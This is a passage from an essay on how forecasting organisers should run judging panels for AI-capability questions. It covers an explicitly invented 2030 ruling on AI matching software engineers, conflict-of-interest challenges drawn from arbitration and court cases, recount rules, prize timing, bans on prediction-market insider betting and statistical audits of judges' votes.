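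Publication may also make judges less candid with one another. A judge who expects the discussion to be quoted may avoid admitting doubts or raising a half-formed objection, and the panel would lose arguments it needed. The organiser should therefore publish the panel's reasons but no transcript of its discussion. Judges could circulate unsigned drafts so that nobody defends an early version out of pride.

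### A model ruling on the 2030 question

The following ruling is invented, as are the trial and the figures in it.

1. Forecasters estimated the probability that by the end of 2030 AI could do a remote software engineer's job as well as the median engineer. The panel rules No.

2. The panel agreed on its criteria before it saw any evidence. "Could" covers whatever a system available by 31 December 2030 was able to do, whether or not employers used it. The job includes six months of learning one firm's code and dealing with its customers. The median engineer uses the AI tools that firms normally provide. AI does the job "as well" if assessors rate its work as at least equal to such an engineer's in half of all comparisons. The panel chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

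3. The main evidence is a trial of 60 six-month placements, which ended in November 2030. In each placement, assessors compared the AI's work with that of an engineer of about median ability, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI's work as at least equal in 23 placements. In a separate test of 200 short tasks, the AI passed 118 and the median engineer passed 121.

4. The AI needed 30 successful placements and had 23. It usually matched the engineer at writing code to a specification, but fell behind when customers changed their minds. The panel gave the short tasks little weight because they involved no customers, and it would have done the same if the AI had won. It disregarded a lab's report of a more successful trial because the lab withheld the underlying work. It disregarded a trade union's report of a failed trial for the same reason.

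5. Seven more successful placements would have changed the result. So would a narrower question about writing code to a specification, at which the AI at least equalled the engineer in 41 of the 60 placements.

6. The panel voted No by five to two.

7. The two dissenting judges note that the firms in seven placements gave the engineer access to customer records but refused it to the AI. The AI failed in all seven. In the dissenters' view, these failures reflect the firms' caution, and the question asks about ability. Seven more successes would have brought the AI to 30.

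8. The majority replies that the AI succeeded in 23 of the other 53 placements, or 43%. At that rate, access to the records would have added about three successes, for a total of 26.

9. A works for an AI lab, B has a grant from one and C has an open bet on No. They answered written questions but took no part in the discussion or the vote. D has no seat because D's former lab refused to let D disclose any shares. E voted. E's forecasts on this question were between 35% and 60%, and the organiser no longer scores them. The organiser granted no waivers.

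10. The judges' names and declarations are already public. The organiser will publish their individual votes one year after this ruling becomes final.

A forecaster who had predicted Yes could dispute this ruling without accusing anyone of bad faith. The majority assumed that the AI would have done no better at the seven cautious firms than elsewhere, and someone who knew that those firms had offered unusually easy work could challenge that assumption. The dissenters' conclusion, however, requires that the AI would have succeeded in all seven placements. Even if it had an independent 90% chance of success in each, its chance of succeeding in all seven would be only 48%.

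The panel that rules on accountants in 2033 would probably face the same problem, because many firms won't let an AI see their clients' records. The panel could estimate the missing results as the majority did here, or explain why accountancy needs a different method.

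## Challenging a judge, and repairing a ruling made under a conflict

Suppose a judge on the 2030 panel, F, has spent the past year advising an AI lab and left this off the disclosure form. A forecaster then finds F's name on the lab's website. If the panel hasn't ruled yet, the organiser can replace F. If it has, the organiser must decide whether the ruling can stand.

### How to challenge a judge

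In an arbitration, the parties bring challenges. On a forecasting panel, anyone with a forecast on the question should be able to challenge a judge, as should the other judges and any company that the organiser treats as a party. Hundreds of forecasters may complain about the same alleged conflict of interest, so the secretariat should combine their complaints and apply one decision to all of them.

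A challenger should have to point to a specific fact, give evidence for it and explain why it would make an informed outsider doubt the judge's impartiality. A complaint that F always sounds gloomy about AI would not be enough. But the challenger shouldn't have to prove that F is biased, or even accuse F of it. When India challenged two arbitrators in *Devas*, it said it held both "in high esteem".

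Someone outside the panel should decide the challenge. Metaculus reserves the final say on every resolution, and Rehnquist himself decided the motion to disqualify him in *Laird*. In *Devas*, the treaty gave the decision to the president of the International Court of Justice, Tomka. Before deciding, he told both sides that India had appointed him to another tribunal in 2010, and that Orrego Vicuña was sitting on his court in a current case. Neither side objected. The organiser of the 2030 panel could name a retired judge for this role when the question opens, and should require that judge to complete the same disclosure form as the panel.

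Tomka invited comments from the investors and both arbitrators, and ruled 133 days after India's request. A panel a month from voting can't wait that long. Two weeks should be enough for a dispute about whether F advised a lab.

The organiser also needs someone to replace F. It could appoint two reserve judges at the start. They would read the evidence in the same stages as the panel and record their own votes, but stay out of the discussion. The secretariat would decide in advance which reserve steps in first, and keep that secret. Otherwise a forecaster might challenge F mainly because the first reserve was known to favour Yes.

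### Fifteen days or thirty

The *Devas* arbitration used the 1976 rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which give parties half as long to object as the IBA guidelines do. The two periods also start at different points.

| | UNCITRAL rules, 1976 | IBA guidelines, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 15 days | 30 days |
| When the time starts | When the party hears of the appointment or learns of the conflict | When the party receives a disclosure, learns of the conflict, or would have learned of it through reasonable enquiry |
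| Effect of silence | The challenge is too late | The party has accepted the conflict, unless it is on the non-waivable red list |

In *Devas*, whether India had brought its challenge in time depended mainly on when the time limit began to run. The investors had told India about Orrego Vicuña's appointment in July 2012, and Lalonde had accepted his in February 2013. India hired new lawyers in May 2013. Three days later, it said, it learned of the two arbitrators' earlier awards and of Orrego Vicuña's book chapter, and it announced its challenge the same day. The investors replied that India could have found all this when it first heard the names. Tomka held that the rules required actual knowledge, so India was in time.

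Under the current IBA guidelines, India's challenge would probably have come months too late, because a reasonable enquiry would have turned up the awards and the chapter. In the original version, the time limit ran only from when a party learned of the conflict, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Revised IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* (2024). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Given the green light* interprets the change as requiring the parties to investigate early.

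Neither starting point suits a question with thousands of forecasters. If the time limit starts when a challenger learns of a tie, it never really expires, because some forecaster will always have just learned of it. It also seems unreasonable to expect a person with one forecast and no money at stake to investigate seven judges.

The organiser could instead give forecasters 30 days to object, starting when the secretariat posts the tie on the question's page and emails them. Ties that the secretariat never posted would have no deadline. This would also give judges a reason to disclose their ties, since a minor tie that F declares would be settled after a month, while forecasters could still object years later to one that F left out. A failure to object should never waive the most serious ties, such as A's job at a lab.

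### Challenges as a tactic

A deadline for challenging a judge stops forecasters from holding back a complaint until they see the ruling. Suppose someone who has forecast Yes learns in 2028 that a judge has a disqualifying tie and mentions it only if the panel rules No. If each hearing has an even chance of going either way, this forecaster wins 50% of the time at the first hearing and another 25% at the second, so keeping quiet raises the chance of a favourable result from 50% to 75%.

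The investors in *Devas* feared something similar. They argued that under an actual-knowledge rule, lawyers could wait for a convenient moment to tell their client about an arbitrator's past. Tomka answered only that India's challenge was not frivolous and that considering it would not seriously interrupt the case. The case had only reached its first procedural meeting, and that answer would have been much harder to give after a hearing.

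Parties can also use challenges to delay a case or to deprive the other side of a good arbitrator, as the 2014 version of the IBA guidelines warned. An organiser can discourage both tactics by letting the panel keep working while the outside judge decides, and by filling an empty seat from the reserves. With reserves available, a lab that gets a well-informed critic removed might face another one.

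### When the conflict comes out after the ruling

Under the IBA guidelines, an arbitrator's failure to disclose a tie doesn't necessarily mean a conflict exists. F may have forgotten a single unpaid phone call with the lab. The person deciding the challenge should therefore ask whether the tie itself would have kept F off the panel. As in *Halliburton*, F's silence still counts as evidence, particularly if F answered No to a direct question on the form.

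An arbitrator's duty to be impartial lasts until the final award is made and any period for correcting it has ended. If F joined a lab two months after the ruling became final, the new job alone would not be grounds for reopening the ruling, but job talks that began before the vote would be.

In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered whether a judgment could stand when the judge had overlooked a conflict of interest. John Liljeberg and a health company both claimed to own a corporation that planned to build a hospital near New Orleans. Judge Robert Collins tried the case without a jury and ruled for Liljeberg. Collins was also a trustee of Loyola University, which was negotiating to sell Liljeberg land for the hospital, and its chances of a sale depended largely on Liljeberg winning. Collins had attended trustees' meetings about the land but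 had forgotten about the deal by the time of the trial. He was reminded within days of entering his judgment, while he could still have stepped aside, and told nobody. The health company learned of the conflict about ten months after an appeal court had upheld the ruling. It asked for the judgment to be set aside, and the appeal court eventually did so.

The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court by five votes to four. It held that Collins had broken the disqualification law even though he had forgotten the tie, because an outsider would have expected him to know about it. To decide whether the breach should undo the judgment, the Court considered the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk of injustice in other cases and the harm to public confidence in the courts, and concluded that it should. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, dissented. He thought that a judge could hardly withdraw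 over a fact he didn't have in mind, and objected to reopening a final judgment.

The majority's approach suits a forecasting panel better, because forecasters can't know what F remembered. But Collins had decided the case alone, so the only remedy was to try it again. A panel of seven has six votes besides F's, so it may not need to start over.

### Recount first, then rehear

If F should not have voted, the secretariat can start by removing F's vote. On a panel of seven, an answer needs four votes to win. If the winning answer still has four without F, no replacement could have changed the result.

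| Final vote | How the conflicted judges voted | Votes left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, 5–2 | One voted No | 4–2 | The ruling passes the recount |
| No, 4–3 | One voted Yes | 4–2 | The ruling passes the recount |
| No, 4–3 | One voted No | 3–3 | A reserve judge decides |
| No, 5–2 | Two voted No | 3–2 | Two reserve judges vote |

In the last row, No still leads, but two replacements who voted Yes would make it 4–3 for Yes. So the test should be whether the winning answer still has four votes.

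A recount doesn't remove F's influence on the other judges, but the organiser can check for it using the votes they recorded before seeing one another's arguments. Suppose the panel ruled No by five to two, with F in the majority. If the other six favoured No by four to two before the discussion, F's arguments can't have produced the majority. If they were split three to three, one of them changed sides after hearing F, and the organiser should have the question reheard.

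It should check the panel's definitions in the same way. If F cast the deciding vote on what "median engineer" means, every later vote depended on F's choice. A rehearing is also necessary if F wrote the summary that the others relied on, or if a conflicted staff member chose the evidence. The recount doesn't help in that last case, because the staff member had no vote to remove.

A rehearing needs a new panel, since the old one has already heard F. If a conflict affected only the vote, a reserve judge can take the conflicted judge's seat. The reserve will realise that the panel is split, because nobody calls on a reserve otherwise, but needn't know how each colleague voted. If the organiser can't find enough judges for a rehearing, it should withdraw the ruling and resolve the question as Ambiguous.

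### Scores and prizes

Under the Metaculus (2025) competition rules, re-resolving a question generally doesn't change prizes or final placements already announced, although Metaculus may choose to award extra prizes.

This is a sensible default for money. A winner who did nothing wrong may have spent the prize, and recovering $500 from someone in another country would probably cost more than $500. But the policy leaves the forecasters who were right with nothing, so the organiser should make such cases rare by waiting before paying. It could hold all prizes for 60 days after a ruling, treat the ruling as final only then, and ask prediction markets to wait as well. The drawback is that a threat against the judge would have 60 more days in which it might succeed.

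After that, the organiser would reopen a ruling only over a tie that a judge had hidden or that no one could have waived. It would correct the scores whenever a ruling changed, since that takes almost no effort and people will rely on forecasters' records for years. Winners would keep their prizes unless they had bribed a judge or knowingly concealed the conflict. People with private bets should agree beforehand whether a corrected ruling counts. For C and the person who took the other side, counting it would reverse a $10,000 payment.

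### Betting on a ruling before it is public

Once the panel has voted, the judges and the secretariat know the result before traders in a prediction market do. Suppose a share that pays $1 on a No costs 40 cents, and the panel has just voted No in private. A staff member who buys $10,000 worth of these shares will receive $25,000 when the ruling comes out. It would be worse if a judge bought the shares first and then voted No to make them pay.

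Most of the recent cases involve people who knew a result but had no power to decide it. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, used the company's confidential data to bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between October and December 2025 he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on what people searched for on Google, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The charges, which prosecutors made public in May 2026, are the first of their kind against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). In September, Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026)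 reported that his lawyers had asked the court to dismiss the charges.

OpenAI has fired an employee who, one of its executives said, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by Wired, adds that the company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts made a total of more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, The Information reported. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. The bettors may have had inside knowledge or just guessed well.

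The closest parallel to a judge is an auditor, whom outsiders also trust to be independent. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case at an audit firm.

An organiser shouldn't assume that judges' employers forbid betting on prediction markets. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others, and found that few had explicit rules on these markets. Existing rules follow two models. OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain. The data storage company Seagate forbids "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*.

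Seagate's model is better for a panel because it bans bets by subject, so the organiser would only have to prove that a judge placed the bet. Under OpenAI's model, the organiser would have to prove what the judge knew and when, and a judge who bet before seeing any evidence might have broken no rule. For the 2030 panel, the ban should cover bets on this question and any closely tied to it, from the day a judge or staff member joins until the ruling is final. It should also cover trades in the shares of the labs under assessment while the panel is deliberating.

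The ban on trading must also cover tips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) advises companies to tell staff and contractors not to trade on what they learn at work or help others do so. A judge who tells a friend that "it isn't looking good for Yes" has helped someone else trade. Metaculus bars its employees, their immediate families and the people they live with from its competitions, and a panel could apply the same rule to its judges and secretariat.

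Enforcement depends largely on the markets. ABC News reports that Kalshi, the largest US-based prediction market, compares its customers' names with lists of campaign staff, who may not bet on elections. An organiser could send Kalshi and its competitors a list of judges and staff for the same purpose. From 29 January 2027, a new rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This should also help, but neither measure will catch a judge who bets through a relative.

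The organiser can also leave people less time to profit. It could announce the date of the final vote well in advance, so that markets can stop trading before it, and publish the result within an hour of the count. The written reasons could follow a week later.

### Checking the votes for bias

An organiser with a long record of rulings can check whether its conflict-of-interest rules are strict enough. For each ruling, it notes which answer would have benefited the judges with ties. It then compares how often those judges voted for that answer with how often the other judges on the same panel did. Everyone on a panel has the same evidence, so strong evidence alone can't explain a gap.

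One judge's voting record is rarely enough to show bias. Suppose a judge who sits under a waiver votes for the answer that suits their funder in eight of ten close rulings, while judges without ties split evenly. An unbiased judge would favour that answer at least eight times by chance about 5.5% of the time. If the organiser checks all seven members of a standing panel and none is biased, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will have such a record.

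Real bias is also easy to miss. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of voting for the funder's answer each time, a bias as large as the one in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment. If the organiser acts only when a judge favours the funder in at least nine of ten votes, it would catch this judge only 15% of the time. An unbiased judge would reach that threshold about 1% of the time.

Combining the judges helps, but slowly. The figures below are for 20 invented rulings, each by two judges with ties and five without.

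| | Votes | For the answer that would benefit the tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with ties | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Judges without ties | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 33 points, so the record is consistent with both no bias and a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the organiser would need nearly 60 rulings if the gap were 15 points and about 550 if it were five points, roughly what a relative risk of 1.1 would produce. At 20 rulings a year, a council would take about three years to reach the first number and 27 to reach the second.

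These estimates assume that votes are independent and that every ruling is close. A council that usually agreed would need more rulings, because unanimous ones reveal no gap. If the same two people had all the ties, the audit would mostly measure those two people. The organiser should use the votes cast before the discussion, because a judge who persuades everyone else leaves no gap in the final count.

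A clear gap could still have an innocent cause, since lab employees may be more optimistic about AI. Questions about rival labs would help separate optimism from loyalty. An optimist would tend to vote Yes on any lab's model, while a loyal employee would be more generous to their own lab's. A single organiser is unlikely to have enough rulings of both kinds, so forecasting platforms would have to record judges' lab ties and votes in the same format and combine them.
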